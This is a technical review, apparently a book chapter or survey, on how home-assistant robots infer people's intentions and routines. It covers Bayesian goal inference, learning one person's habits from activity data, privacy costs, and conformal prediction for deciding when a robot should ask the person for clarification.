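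The alternative is to put the mistake into the model. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that Ana starts a long cooking job on one in fifty of the mornings when she means to leave. One way to get that figure is to suppose that she loses track of time on one such morning in fifteen, and that she then starts a long cooking job three times in ten, as she does on her mornings at home. If she never does so when she is aware of the time, the robot has three hypotheses:

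| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the stew | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving, aware of the time | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving, has lost track of time | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Not leaving | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.625 |

The probability that she means to leave is still 37.5%. But the robot can now infer that if she does mean to leave, she has lost track of the time, so a reminder would tell her something new.

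People often make mistakes because they don't plan all the way to the end, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled this in their 2020 system. Their simulated person considers a limited number of possibilities, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then thinks again. The system infers the goal and the partial plans together. In one maze, someone who wants the blue gem uses up a key on the nearest door, without realising that reaching the gem takes two more keys. No successful plan for reaching the gem starts that way, but the system still infers that it is the goal, because a short-sighted person who wanted it might well do this.

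On ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, the system's goal probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, against 0.51 for a model that treats errors as random actions. On one path, someone went the wrong way and then turned back. The random-action model kept favouring the wrong gem because it treats undoing a step as a fairly ordinary mistake. Eight people is a very small sample, but the system also worked on mazes that five real people had solved. Three-quarters of the way through, its top guess was right 79% of the time.

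Short-sighted planning would explain Ana's stew if she never thought as far ahead as 8:30. If she made the plan last night and forgot it this morning, that is a failure of memory, which needs a separate model.

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) test an assistant that advises simulated people and infers their biases as well as their goals. One task was planning a day of sightseeing. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If a person with this bias refuses a distant museum, an assistant that ignores the bias will infer that the person dislikes museums. Plans were better when the assistant inferred whether each person had the bias than when it assumed that everybody did or that nobody did, and the advantage was clear after 11 interactions.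 Inferring how optimistic each person was about demand also helped in a second task, managing a shop's stock.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from biases

These systems work because their designers specified which kinds of mistake to look for. De Peuter and Kaski gave their assistant a model of the anchoring bias, so it only had to infer whether a person had that bias. Without such assumptions, more than one combination of goals and mistakes can explain the same actions.

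Ana's nightly cake shows why. At least three explanations predict that she will eat it every evening:

- She wants the cake and acts on what she wants.
- She wants to stop, but gives in whenever there is cake in the house.
- She wants to stop, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

If all three explanations predict the cake equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, even after a thousand more evenings of observation. The last explanation is absurd, but only the prior rules it out. De Peuter and Kaski report that Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that observers can't always identify biases and preferences together. The 2018 paper's title adds that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is insufficient to solve the problem.

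Extra assumptions can let a robot separate a person's goal from their biases, but someone has to justify those assumptions. A designer might assume that people are efficient except in a few specified ways, or that a bias stays the same across tasks. The second assumption lets the robot measure the bias when it knows the goal. If Ana tells the robot which mornings she has to be at work by nine, and she is still cooking at 8:40 on two out of thirty, the robot can estimate how often she loses track of time. It can use that estimate on other mornings, provided she told the truth and telling the robot doesn't make her more careful.

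De Peuter and Kaski also cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that biases can make behaviour *more* informative about what people want, but that an incorrect model of the bias can lead to poor inferences. For example, if someone always overreacts to small preferences, an observer who knows this can easily infer what they want, while one who doesn't could easily misread them.

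### Long-term goals share their first steps

Inverse planning can distinguish two goals only when the person does something that serves one better than the other. Baker and colleagues give the example of a chef who sends for two eggs, which is equally useful for a frittata and a soufflé. With long-term goals, this ambiguity lasts much longer. At 7:30 Ana showers, gets dressed and makes coffee, as she would whether she were going to the office, working from home or meeting a friend at ten. If the robot began with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for these goals, it still has them when she finishes her coffee. Its estimate at this stage depends almost entirely on the prior, which is why learning her routine matters so much.

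Goals with distant deadlines are harder still to infer, because the person can put off acting on them. Suppose Ana intends to finish a three-hour tax return by Friday. Watching a film on Tuesday evening doesn't make that goal any harder to reach, since she can do the return on Wednesday or Thursday. To the robot, her Tuesday looks the same as that of someone with no tax return to finish. Her behaviour shows the intention only once she acts on it or runs out of time.

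Running out of time causes a different problem. At 9:15 no plan gets Ana to her desk by nine, so the extra cost is infinite and the method rules out that goal, even if she still meant to be there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise methods like Ramírez and Geffner's for assuming that people can always still reach their goals. Their 2020 system can keep an impossible goal as a candidate, but they list two limitations that directly affect inferring long-term intentions. The system considers a finite set of goals, and it treats each goal as final rather than as a step towards something larger.

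People also have several aims at once, so the robot may have to consider combinations of aims. Ten aims can form 1,023 combinations. An action that looks wasteful for one aim may be efficient for two together. For example, going by way of the supermarket is a detour if Ana only wants to get home, but it is efficient if she also needs onions.

*Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) addresses part of this by splitting the inference into two levels. The helper first compares the person's movements with the shortest route to each possible subtask, such as picking up a key. It then estimates how well that subtask fits each final goal. Both comparisons use exp(−extra cost), as in the fridge calculation. When the person completes a subtask, the posterior becomes the prior for the next stage.

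Their tests show the risk of choosing too early. In one layout, the way to the red goal passes close to the green one, so a helper that commits as soon as one goal seems slightly more likely settles on green and never reconsiders. With two possible goals, the committing helper shortened the journey in more runs than one that kept updating its probabilities (77% against 70%), but it did so in fewer runs with four goals (59% against 67%) and with six (48% against 55%).

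Shen and colleagues also tested what happens when people don't follow the best plan. When the simulated person made a random move 20% of the time, the journey took 75 steps without help, 51 with the helper that kept updating, and 60 with the committing helper. It took 52 with a helper that treated every goal as equally likely throughout, so the updating helper's inferences saved only about one step. The simulated journeys took 40 to 75 steps without help, in a grid of rooms with at most six destinations. Ana's intentions can last for days, and the robot sees only what she does in the kitchen.

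## Learning one person's routines over weeks

A robot can build its prior for Ana's morning from records of what she did at the same hour on other days.

The simplest method is counting. Suppose Ana left by 8:30 on 18 of the 20 weekdays the robot has watched. The robot then estimates a 90% chance that she will leave by 8:30 tomorrow. Twenty days is a small sample, so a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 97%.

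A single count also hides differences between days. If both exceptions were Fridays, she left on time on all 16 of the other days but on only two of the four Fridays, so 90% is wrong for every weekday. Counting each weekday separately fixes this but bases each figure on only four mornings. Counting separately by what she is doing at 8:15 provides no data for a morning when she is making a stew, because she has never started one before work. More complex models make up for the shortage of data by using data from similar situations or other people, or a language model's general knowledge.

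### A model trained on many people, then on one

Sun and colleagues use data from other people to help learn one person's routines. Most existing datasets had a few records from each of many people, so the team made two that follow individuals for longer.

For the first dataset, 19 people described their habits and preferences in a questionnaire. ChatGPT then simulated each person and wrote dated lists of their daily behaviour, using a fixed set of rooms, objects and actions. A program repaired most of the impossible entries, and the researchers discarded the rest. The second dataset holds the routines that people acted out and labelled in the virtual apartment, which had 6 rooms and 206 usable objects. The system also recorded the time, duration, object and position for each action.

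The model has four small neural networks, which predict the next action, its duration, the short-term intention and the long-term intention. Each is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with only one encoder layer and one decoder layer. Actions come from a list of 26, but intentions are phrases in ordinary language. Sentence-BERT turns each phrase into a vector, or list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. Learning about "make breakfast" therefore also helps the network with "cook some eggs", whereas a method that counts phrases would treat the two as unrelated.

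The networks first learn general patterns from the 19 simulated personalities. Sun and colleagues then fine-tune a copy for each of the eight test participants, using 70% of that participant's records for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Four of the participants were people, and GPT-4 simulated the other four.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Top-1 counts only the model's best guess, while top-5 accepts the true label anywhere among its five best guesses. The baseline is a similar network trained end to end, without separate stages for actions and intentions. It can't distinguish long-term intentions from short-term ones, so it has no long-term score.

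| Participant | Long-term, top-1 | Long-term, top-5 | Short-term, top-1 | Baseline short-term, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P01 (simulated) | 73 | 79 | 62 | 9 |
| P02 (simulated) | 62 | 79 | 63 | 13 |
| P03 (simulated) | 30 | 52 | 41 | 4 |
| P04 (simulated) | 64 | 74 | 66 | 1 |
| P05 (human) | 76 | 90 | 76 | 4 |
| P06 (human) | 32 | 50 | 27 | 3 |
| P07 (human) | 84 | 96 | 58 | 56 |
| P08 (human) | 82 | 89 | 39 | 13 |

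The results differ greatly between people. The true long-term label was nearly always in the robot's top five guesses for P07, but it was missing half the time for P06. That matters because the robot uses those five guesses to check for conflicts.

The long-term intentions of P07 and P08 were much easier to predict than their short-term ones, possibly because the long-term network also uses the participant's own intention labels. A person's usual purpose can also be easier to predict than a momentary one.

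The baseline is too weak to show how good the model is. The baseline was right less than 15% of the time for most participants, and Sun and colleagues did not test a simple method based on counts, such as always guessing the person's most common purpose at that hour. P07's results suggest that such a method might have done well. The baseline predicted only 8% of P07's actions but 56% of the purposes, probably because a few purposes made up most of P07's record.

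The test also made the robot's job easier than it would be in a home. The networks received actions and objects as symbols, so they didn't have to recognise anything through a camera. To supply the same data, Ana would have to label the purpose of everything she did for weeks. People acting out their usual day also have little reason to forget an appointment, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the model would work on a morning like Ana's.

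### Predicting which objects someone will need

Other methods avoid most of the labelling by recording where objects are. If a mug moves from the cupboard to the table at about seven every morning, a robot can put it there at ten to seven without inferring why the person wants it. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (Patel and Chernova, 2022) presents STOT, a neural network trained to predict these movements, and HOMER, a dataset of five simulated households over more than 50 days. The dataset combines crowdsourced accounts of how people do everyday activities with data on when they do them.

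The HOMER dataset had only one script per activity, so a resident who ate cereal for breakfast ate it every day. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) added alternatives for 17 activities, such as oatmeal for breakfast. The new dataset, HOMER+, covers three households, 24 activities and 59 movable objects.

Their model, SLaTe-PRO, works in ten-minute steps:

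1. It turns the latest object movements into a vector of 16 numbers, does the same for the activity label, such as "having breakfast", and averages the two.
2. A transformer predicts the next vector from the vectors so far and the time of day.
3. The model converts the predicted vector back into probabilities for the location of each object and for the next activity.
4. It repeats the prediction to look further ahead, usually 30 minutes, and the robot moves the objects the person is likely to need.

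The history in step 2 lets the model learn that someone who ate breakfast at seven probably won't eat it again at nine. STOT had only the current arrangement of objects and the time.

The researchers trained each model on 60 days per household and tested it on 10 more. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted movements that happened) and recall (the share of actual movements that the model predicted). STOT scored 0.43, while SLaTe-PRO scored 0.52 from objects alone and 0.57 when it also had activity labels. These scores come from replaying recorded days. SLaTe-PRO did much worse in later tests where the simulated person responded to the robot.

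Regular habits were much easier to predict. SLaTe-PRO's F1 was 0.22 higher for objects used in activities whose start times varied by less than half an hour than for objects used in activities whose start times varied by more than an hour. In one household, the time the resident used toothpaste varied by about five minutes, and every method scored 0.97 on predicting its use. For many irregular choices, Patel and colleagues found nothing in the record that would help a robot do better than chance.

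In those cases SLaTe-PRO can ask a question. It picks the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, which is called the highest expected information gain. If a robot is 90% sure that Ana is leaving, a truthful yes or no gives it 0.47 bits of information on average. Once the stew has lowered that figure to 37.5%, the average rises to 0.95 bits.

When the answers were always correct, asking questions raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.60 overall, and from 0.43 to 0.49 for the least regular activities. However, the model asked a question for about 18% of its predictions, which would be about one question an hour for a robot that predicts every ten minutes.

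Patel and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real robot. The resident usually had an apple and coffee and then left for work, but sometimes had cereal or worked from home. When the robot acted on its most likely prediction, it tended to fail on the less usual mornings, but asking allowed it to help on either kind of morning.

### Counting with help from a language model

Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026), in *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, go back to predicting by counting. Their method, GLOBE, searches past days for the sequence of activities the person has done so far today. If it finds no match, it drops the earliest activity and tries again. To predict the next activity, it counts which activities followed the matching sequence. It predicts the next object the same way, considering only objects the person has used in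 that activity.

Suppose Ana showered, dressed and made coffee on 20 mornings, then left on 18 of them. After her coffee, GLOBE gives leaving a probability of 0.9. If she starts a stew at 8:15 on a Tuesday instead, GLOBE finds no match for the sequence until it has dropped every activity before the stew. Suppose she has started a stew on five Sunday afternoons and watched television afterwards on four of them. GLOBE then predicts television on Tuesday morning with a probability of 0.8, because dropping the earlier activities also removed the information about the time of day.

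GLOBE uses a language model, GPT-4.1, only to predict objects, and only when the most likely object has a probability below 0.5. GPT-4.1 receives the activity, the recent objects and up to five candidate objects with probabilities above 0.1, and chooses one of the candidates. It therefore can't suggest an explanation outside the list, such as the person having a day off.

The researchers trained on 65 days of HOMER+ and tested on 10, with these F1 scores:

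| Method | Activity | Object | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBE | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Counts alone | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Language model alone | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

SLaTe-PRO scores higher here than in its own paper because Gonzalez and colleagues evaluate predictions of the next activity and object, not all the movements in the next half hour. Their figure of 0.43 for STOT isn't comparable with the others because they took it from the earlier paper.

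Counting alone scored within 0.02 of SLaTe-PRO, and adding the language model raised the score by only 0.01. GLOBE trained in about 8 seconds, while SLaTe-PRO took more than three hours. However, GLOBE was slower at prediction because it calls the language model. It took 192 seconds, compared with 93 for SLaTe-PRO and less than one for counting alone.

Gonzalez and colleagues also made a noisy version of HOMER+ in which people, pets or toddlers move objects about. GLOBE's mean score was higher than SLaTe-PRO's by 0.09 with people, 0.20 with pets and 0.05 with toddlers, although SLaTe-PRO predicted objects better in the toddler test. GLOBE's activity score stayed at 0.80 throughout, as expected, because it predicts activities from labels that the noise did not change. The comparison did not include counts alone, so it is unclear how much of GLOBE's advantage came from the language model. Calling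 the language model less often lowered the scores, which suggests that it helped.

HOMER+ may also favour methods that count how often things happen. Its generator draws the time of each activity from a distribution and chooses between cereal and oatmeal at random. The simulated residents don't change their routines because of a dentist appointment or a message from a manager, so a more capable model has no such reasons to infer. *PACT* (2026) uses simulated people with lasting traits and with intentions that change over several days, so it would better test whether a model can learn more than frequencies.

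### What is lost without a goal

SLaTe-PRO and GLOBE predict what a person will do or use next without representing the person's goals. Patel and Chernova (2026) argue that action-level prediction "discards the intentional structure of behavior".

A robot that records only a person's actions, and not the goals behind them, can't recognise when one action substitutes for another. Suppose Ana takes the 8:40 bus to work every day and it stops running. The record of her actions gives the robot no reason to expect her to take her bicycle, but a model that includes her goal of getting to work does, because cycling is another way to get there.

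Another problem is that the robot can't distinguish an action that is only unusual from one that disrupts the person's plans. Ana has never watered her plants or started a stew at 8:15 on a weekday, so an action predictor gives both the same low probability. But watering takes three minutes, while the stew takes two hours and makes her late.

The loss also affects what the robot does. When Patel and colleagues tested SLaTe-PRO in unusual situations, it kept setting out and tidying away objects even if the person was ill or on holiday. If someone had breakfast in bed, it tried to take the breakfast things back to where they were normally used. If someone repotted plants in kitchen bowls, it tried to put the bowls away.

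Inferring a goal without learning habits has the opposite weakness. Patel and Chernova point out that a method that treats goals as equally likely at all hours can't use the time of day to predict that someone will have coffee at eight, or predict that they will add cream and sugar.

Their own system, GAP, combines the two. A language model reads the activity logs and creates a list of goals, such as a breakfast of cereal or oatmeal, then assigns past actions to them. For each goal, GAP learns the person's usual order of actions. It uses a particle filter to infer the current goal and a transformer to predict the next one and when it will start. If the robot does one of the steps, the goal stays the same and GAP can still predict the rest. But GAP builds its goals from past activity, so it would have no goal for Ana's first dentist appointment.

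### The first days with a new person

A robot that needs 60 days of records is not much use on its first day. The usual solution to this cold-start problem is to begin with what people in general do and gradually shift to what the individual does.

Suppose 70% of people with jobs like Ana's leave by 8:30, and the robot counts that figure as ten days of watching her, so its estimate starts at 7/10. If she leaves by 8:30 on the first three mornings, the estimate rises to 10/13, or 77%. After 18 such departures in 20 days it is 25/30, or 83%, and after 54 in 60 days it is 61/70, or 87%. The general figure affects the estimate less as the robot observes her for more days. Sun and colleagues' two-stage training follows the same idea.

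Language models are another source of general knowledge. *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction* (Doctorarastoo, Flanigan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could make coherent predictions of daily activities without any examples. One or two examples improved the predictions, but the gains soon levelled off.

Lee and colleagues built a system that learns one person's routine day by day. After each day, a vision-language model reviews the video and updates a written memory, which divides the routine into phases and lists how to help in each. Over five days of a desk breakfast lasting about four minutes, the delay before the system first predicted the right help fell from about five seconds to one. It sometimes offered help too readily, when the person had only briefly handled a familiar object. The test used recordings of one person's short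 routine, so it doesn't show that the system could learn the routines of a working week as quickly.

General knowledge can also be wrong about ordinary days. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026), people simulated without real time-use data did almost no work, even in a group with a clear workday. A robot that started from those simulations wouldn't expect Ana to leave for work.

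*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulations against 43 hours of real activity in a shared office, focusing on five people with several days of records each. Language models simulated these people's days from different kinds of information, and the researchers compared how much time the real and simulated people spent on each activity. The divergence between them, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.24 when the simulations used people's written descriptions of themselves and 0.21 when they used only a name and pronouns, so the descriptions did not help. It fell to 0.010 when the simulations used statistics from the real records, but they were then compared with those same records.

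All the simulations made people too regular. On a similar scale, the real people's days differed from one another by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.043 to 0.064 for simulations based on descriptions and 0.018 for those based on statistics alone. This is a concern for the general stage of Sun and colleagues' training, which relied on questionnaire descriptions. It also fits their finding that the model's best guess at the next action was right 57% to 81% of the time for simulated participants but only 42% to 59% for real people. A robot that learns from overly regular people may treat an ordinary variation in Ana's morning as a sign that something is wrong.

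### When the routine changes

A neural network that keeps learning can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Bartoli, Doğan and Leite (2024), in *STREAK*, use two methods to prevent this in a network that learns object movements in one household after another. One is rehearsal, in which the network retrains on a small set of representative past examples. The other adds a penalty to the training objective:

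penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

Each weight is one of the network's adjustable numbers. Fᵢ measures how important weight i was for the earlier household, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty for changing weights. The penalty is larger for more important weights, so training can still change the unimportant ones freely. These methods reduced forgetting when the network moved between homes, but when one person's life changes, it also matters whether the old routine will come back.

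In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, a robot searched for objects in the home of a simulated resident who was ill from day 14 to day 23 and from day 32 to day 41. One simple method listed every room where the robot had seen an object, most recent first. For objects that changed rooms during the illness, its accuracy at choosing the first room to search fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness and by 31 on the first day of the second. The accuracy of a language model that kept only written notes fell almost as much the second time (48 points) as the first (51 points). The comparison covered only three households, but deleting the sightings from the first illness removed the simple method's advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from those old records.

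In a related test with ten households, the language models wrote 426 notes that listed objects in the rooms where they were kept during a resident's sick week, but none recorded that anyone was ill. When the researchers told one system about the illness, it correctly predicted where the resident's things would go. But in seven of eight runs, a later nightly update deleted that information from its notes. If Ana took a week's leave, a robot relying on notes like these could not tell when to expect her back at work.

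### The cost to privacy

Keeping the full history took less than 75 kilobytes a day in that study, so storage is hardly a problem. Privacy is a stronger reason not to keep everything, and Bartoli and colleagues cite it among their reasons for training without all the past data. A few weeks of records on Ana would show when her home is empty, when she sleeps and when she is ill. They could also include visitors who never agreed to take part.

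*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) divides privacy into control over personal data, respect for the norms of places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, and the right to refuse or pause a device. It warns about silent uploads and says one agreement at the start is rarely enough, because people's abilities change and relatives and staff come and go. Some people feel safer when a device monitors them, while others refuse it even when it could help.

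*Beyond Tasks* (2026) suggests collecting less data, processing it on the device and controlling who can access it. Xu and colleagues limited how often their reminder robot took photographs, processed images locally where possible, agreed with each family where the robot could go, and gave families privacy switches. Some participants still found the robot intrusive.

Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem either. Cheng and colleagues released no video from their office and replaced names with codes. They also removed calendar dates, because someone who knew the office might still recognise a person from their movements. Data from a home is harder to anonymise because so few people live there, and a robot learning Ana's weekday routine needs to know which day it is.

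How much a robot has to record depends on what it predicts. To count Ana's departures, it needs only one timestamp a day from a sensor on the front door. Sun and colleagues' model needs her actions, their purposes, the objects she uses and her position. SLaTe-PRO did almost as well with three-quarters of the activity labels as with all of them, and removing them entirely lowered its F1 from 0.57 to 0.52. A robot might therefore manage without recognising activities in the bedroom or bathroom, although in those tests the model still had the location of every object in the home.

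## Sets of candidate intentions and when a set is too wide to act on

If a robot settles on one explanation for Ana's stew, it will probably be wrong. The stew lowered the probability that she means to leave at 8:30 to 37.5%. Suppose the other 62.5% is split between a day off (30%), working from home (25%) and leaving later (7.5%). Leaving at 8:30 is still the most likely explanation, but if the robot drops the other three and Ana then sits down with a novel, it has no explanation left that fits.

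The robot can keep a candidate set of the intentions it still considers possible. It can wait for evidence that rules some of them out, choose an action that suits all of them, or ask the person. But a set that contains every intention gives the robot no guidance.

### Fixed lists, thresholds and coverage

The simplest rule keeps the k most likely intentions. Another keeps every intention above some probability. A variant adds intentions, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a target such as 90%. The table applies these rules to Ana's stew and to an ordinary morning, when the robot assigns a probability of 90% to leaving at 8:30, 6% to working from home, 3% to a day off and 1% to leaving later.

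| Rule | Ordinary morning | Morning of the stew |
|---|---|---|
| Two most likely | Leaving at 8:30, working from home | Leaving at 8:30, day off |
| Every intention with at least 20% | Leaving at 8:30 | Leaving at 8:30, day off, working from home |
| Most likely first, until the total reaches 90% | Leaving at 8:30 | Leaving at 8:30, day off, working from home |

The fixed list is longer than necessary on the ordinary morning and leaves out a serious possibility on the other morning. The other two rules adapt to the morning, but they work as intended only if the robot's probabilities are accurate. A calibrated set also uses a threshold, but one based on records of how well the model did on past cases.

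Coverage is how often the set contains the true intention, and it rises with the size of the set. If the probabilities for the stew are accurate, the most likely intention alone covers 37.5% of such mornings, two cover 67.5%, three cover 92.5% and all four cover 100%. A designer has to decide how much extra coverage justifies a larger set.

Sun and colleagues chose a list of five long-term intentions because five guesses included the true label around 80% of the time or more for most participants. This list is an uncalibrated set. Its length is the same for everyone, so its coverage varies between participants, from 50% to 96%, with an average of 76%. For the participants at both extremes, the fourth and fifth guesses added no coverage. The robot could not tell from the list how far to trust it for a given person.

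When coverage is low and the list omits the person's true intention, the robot can ask about an activity that fits their plans. A list that is too long can make the robot miss an activity that doesn't fit. For example, if "cook a meal" is fifth on Ana's list, the stew matches it and the robot stays quiet.

### Why a raw probability makes a poor threshold

Telling a robot to act whenever it is 80% sure can go wrong, as Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) show in *When to Act*. They are developing a wearable aid for people with tremor, which should support intended movements but not involuntary ones. Their neural network predicts a person's next action in a kitchen, such as reaching or cutting, from two seconds of data on the person's gaze, hands and surroundings.

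The network chose the right action out of 21 about 40% of the time, and its top five included the right one 70% of the time. When predictions of similar confidence were grouped together, each group's average confidence differed from the share that were correct by an average of 40 percentage points. Since the network was strongly overconfident, this means it was typically about 80% sure and right about 40% of the time.

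Simple corrections closed most of the gap. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number before the softmax turns them into probabilities, and a number above one spreads the probabilities out. It reduced the gap to 0.07. Fitting a curve that converts each confidence into the accuracy observed at that level reduced it to 0.04. The network was still wrong about 60% of the time, but its confidence now roughly matched how often it was right, so a confidence threshold could be used to decide when to act. If the corrected confidences are within 0.05 of the actual accuracy and the device acts only above 0.80, at least 75% of its actions will be right.

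The better of the two corrections adjusts only the confidence of the top guess. It helps a device decide whether to act on that guess, but a robot that keeps several candidates also needs a rule for where to end the list.

### Choosing the threshold from recorded cases

Split conformal prediction finds that cut-off. It works with any model that assigns a confidence to each intention:

1. Collect cases where the true intention is known and which played no part in training the model. Suppose Ana has told the robot what she intended on nine mornings.
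2. For each case, subtract the confidence that the model gave to the true intention from 1. A high score means that the model gave the truth little confidence.
3. Sort the scores. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
4. Choose a target error rate, here 20%. Add one to the number of cases and multiply by 80%, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. Take the 8th smallest score, 0.70. If the multiplication doesn't give a whole number, round up.
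5. On a new morning, keep every intention whose score would be at most 0.70. In other words, keep those with a confidence of at least 0.30.

Suppose that on the tenth morning the model assigns a probability of 0.51 to a day off, 0.39 to working from home and 0.10 to going to the office. Only the first two stay in the candidate set.

Step 4 relies on the tenth morning resembling the other nine. If it does, its true intention is equally likely to have the lowest score of the ten, the second lowest, and so on. In eight of these ten positions, the score is no higher than the 8th smallest recorded score, so the true intention stays in the set with a probability of 80%. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gives the true intention low confidence more often, which lowers the confidence needed to enter the set and makes the sets larger.

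Nine cases are too few for some target error rates. For a 5% target, step 4 gives 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth score, so the robot would have to keep every intention. It needs at least 19 cases before it can exclude any intention at that target.

### An average over mornings

The guarantee applies to average coverage. Suppose nine in ten of Ana's mornings are ordinary. A robot whose set contains the true intention on eight of the nine ordinary mornings, and never on the unusual one, has 80% coverage and meets its target, but it fails on the unusual mornings, when help would matter. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that coverage cannot be guaranteed for each kind of case without stronger assumptions or unlimited data. A robot could calibrate separately for mornings with unusual cooking, but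 it would need records of enough such mornings.

The average is also taken over different possible sets of nine recorded mornings, but Ana's robot has only one set. If those nine mornings were easy, the threshold will be too strict. By the standard formula, about one in ten robots that aim for 80% coverage and calibrate on nine cases will have a true coverage below 63%. With 400 cases, about one in ten will have a true coverage below about 77%.

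Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used 400 cases for KnowNo, their system for robots that plan with a language model. They also tightened the target to be 99% sure of reaching the coverage they wanted. Labelling the cases took only 1.5 to 4 hours, because they could generate as many situations as they liked. Ana's weekday mornings provide only one case a day, so collecting 400 would take about a year and a half.

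### When one person's days change

Split conformal prediction assumes that the new case and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Data from one person can violate this assumption in several ways. If Ana changes jobs in March, her mornings in February are a poor guide to those in April. If she catches a cold on Monday, she will probably still have it on Tuesday, so five mornings in bed give the robot little more information than one. The robot's own help may also change what she does.

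*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal thresholds to detect when a two-armed robot is failing. It notes that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold once the robot is in use, partly because the operator's behaviour can change, and recommends adapting or re-fitting the thresholds in long deployments.

One way to adapt them is to give recent cases more weight, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes as a remedy for gradual drift. Suppose the three highest of Ana's nine scores came from her three latest mornings. The robot gives those three and the new morning a weight of two each, and the other six a weight of one. The total weight is 14, and 80% of that is 11.2. Added up from the lowest score, the weights pass 11.2 only at the highest score, 0.90. The robot now keeps every intention with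 a confidence of at least 0.10, so going to the office returns to the set.

A robot can also adjust its target as it goes along. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Teleoperation*, do this for a robot arm that converts a user's joystick movements into movements of seven joints. Their sets are ranges of movements that the user might have intended. After each case the robot updates its working error rate, α:

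new α = old α + γ × (target error rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the range did not contain the intended movement and 0 if it did, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 20% and their γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α from 0.200 to 0.196, which slightly widens the next range. A hit raises α from 0.200 to 0.201, which slightly narrows it.

This method does not assume that the cases resemble each other, but its guarantee holds only in the long run. After T cases, the formula keeps the average error within 161/T of the target. Ana would need 1,610 working mornings, or about six years, to shrink that margin to 10 percentage points. Raising γ to 0.1 reduces this to 90 mornings, but a single miss then lowers α from 0.20 to 0.12, so the size of the set would change abruptly. These are worst cases, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. *Online conformal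 inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) addresses the same slowness and aims to bring coverage back to the target soon after a change.

All these methods require knowing the person's true intention afterwards. At 8:40 the robot can see that Ana hasn't left, but not whether she forgot or chose to stay. If it records every such morning as a decision to stay, it will calibrate itself to treat forgetting as normal.

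### Asking whenever two options remain

KnowNo uses the size of the set to decide when the robot should ask a question. A language model proposes four possible next steps for the robot and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then gives each option a confidence score, and conformal prediction removes the low-scoring ones. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person to choose. For example, if someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot should ask which bowl they mean.

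If the person always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step, a task fails only when the right option is missing from the set. A coverage guarantee, which bounds how often the right option is missing, therefore also bounds how often the task fails.

If the candidate set at each step of a three-step task has an independent 80% chance of including the right option, all three sets include it only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues therefore score each recorded run by its worst step, where the model's confidence in the right option was lowest. The resulting threshold applies to the whole run.

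In a test of KnowNo, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of runs. It asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of runs. A method that added options until their total confidence reached a target succeeded equally often but asked at 72% of steps. Always following the best guess succeeded in 41% of runs.

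A related test in an office kitchen replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list. As the theory predicts, the robot asked more often with this worse predictor, in 86% of cases instead of 67%, but its plans still met the reliability target of 85%.

### Asking only when the candidates call for different actions

A robot can act without asking when both intentions in its candidate set call for the same help. On the tenth morning, Ana's robot had narrowed her intentions to taking a day off or working from home. If it would peel carrots in either case, it doesn't need to find out which is true. If the candidates were instead taking a day off and going to the office, the first would call for peeling carrots and the second for a reminder, so it would make sense to ask.

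*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into a method called Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP). The robot predicts the person's possible intentions, works out its best action for each, and adds together its confidence in the intentions that lead to the same action. It asks the person only if more than one action remains. In one example, a robot sorting objects would put a carrot in the same bin whether the person's intention was "vegetables" or "produce".

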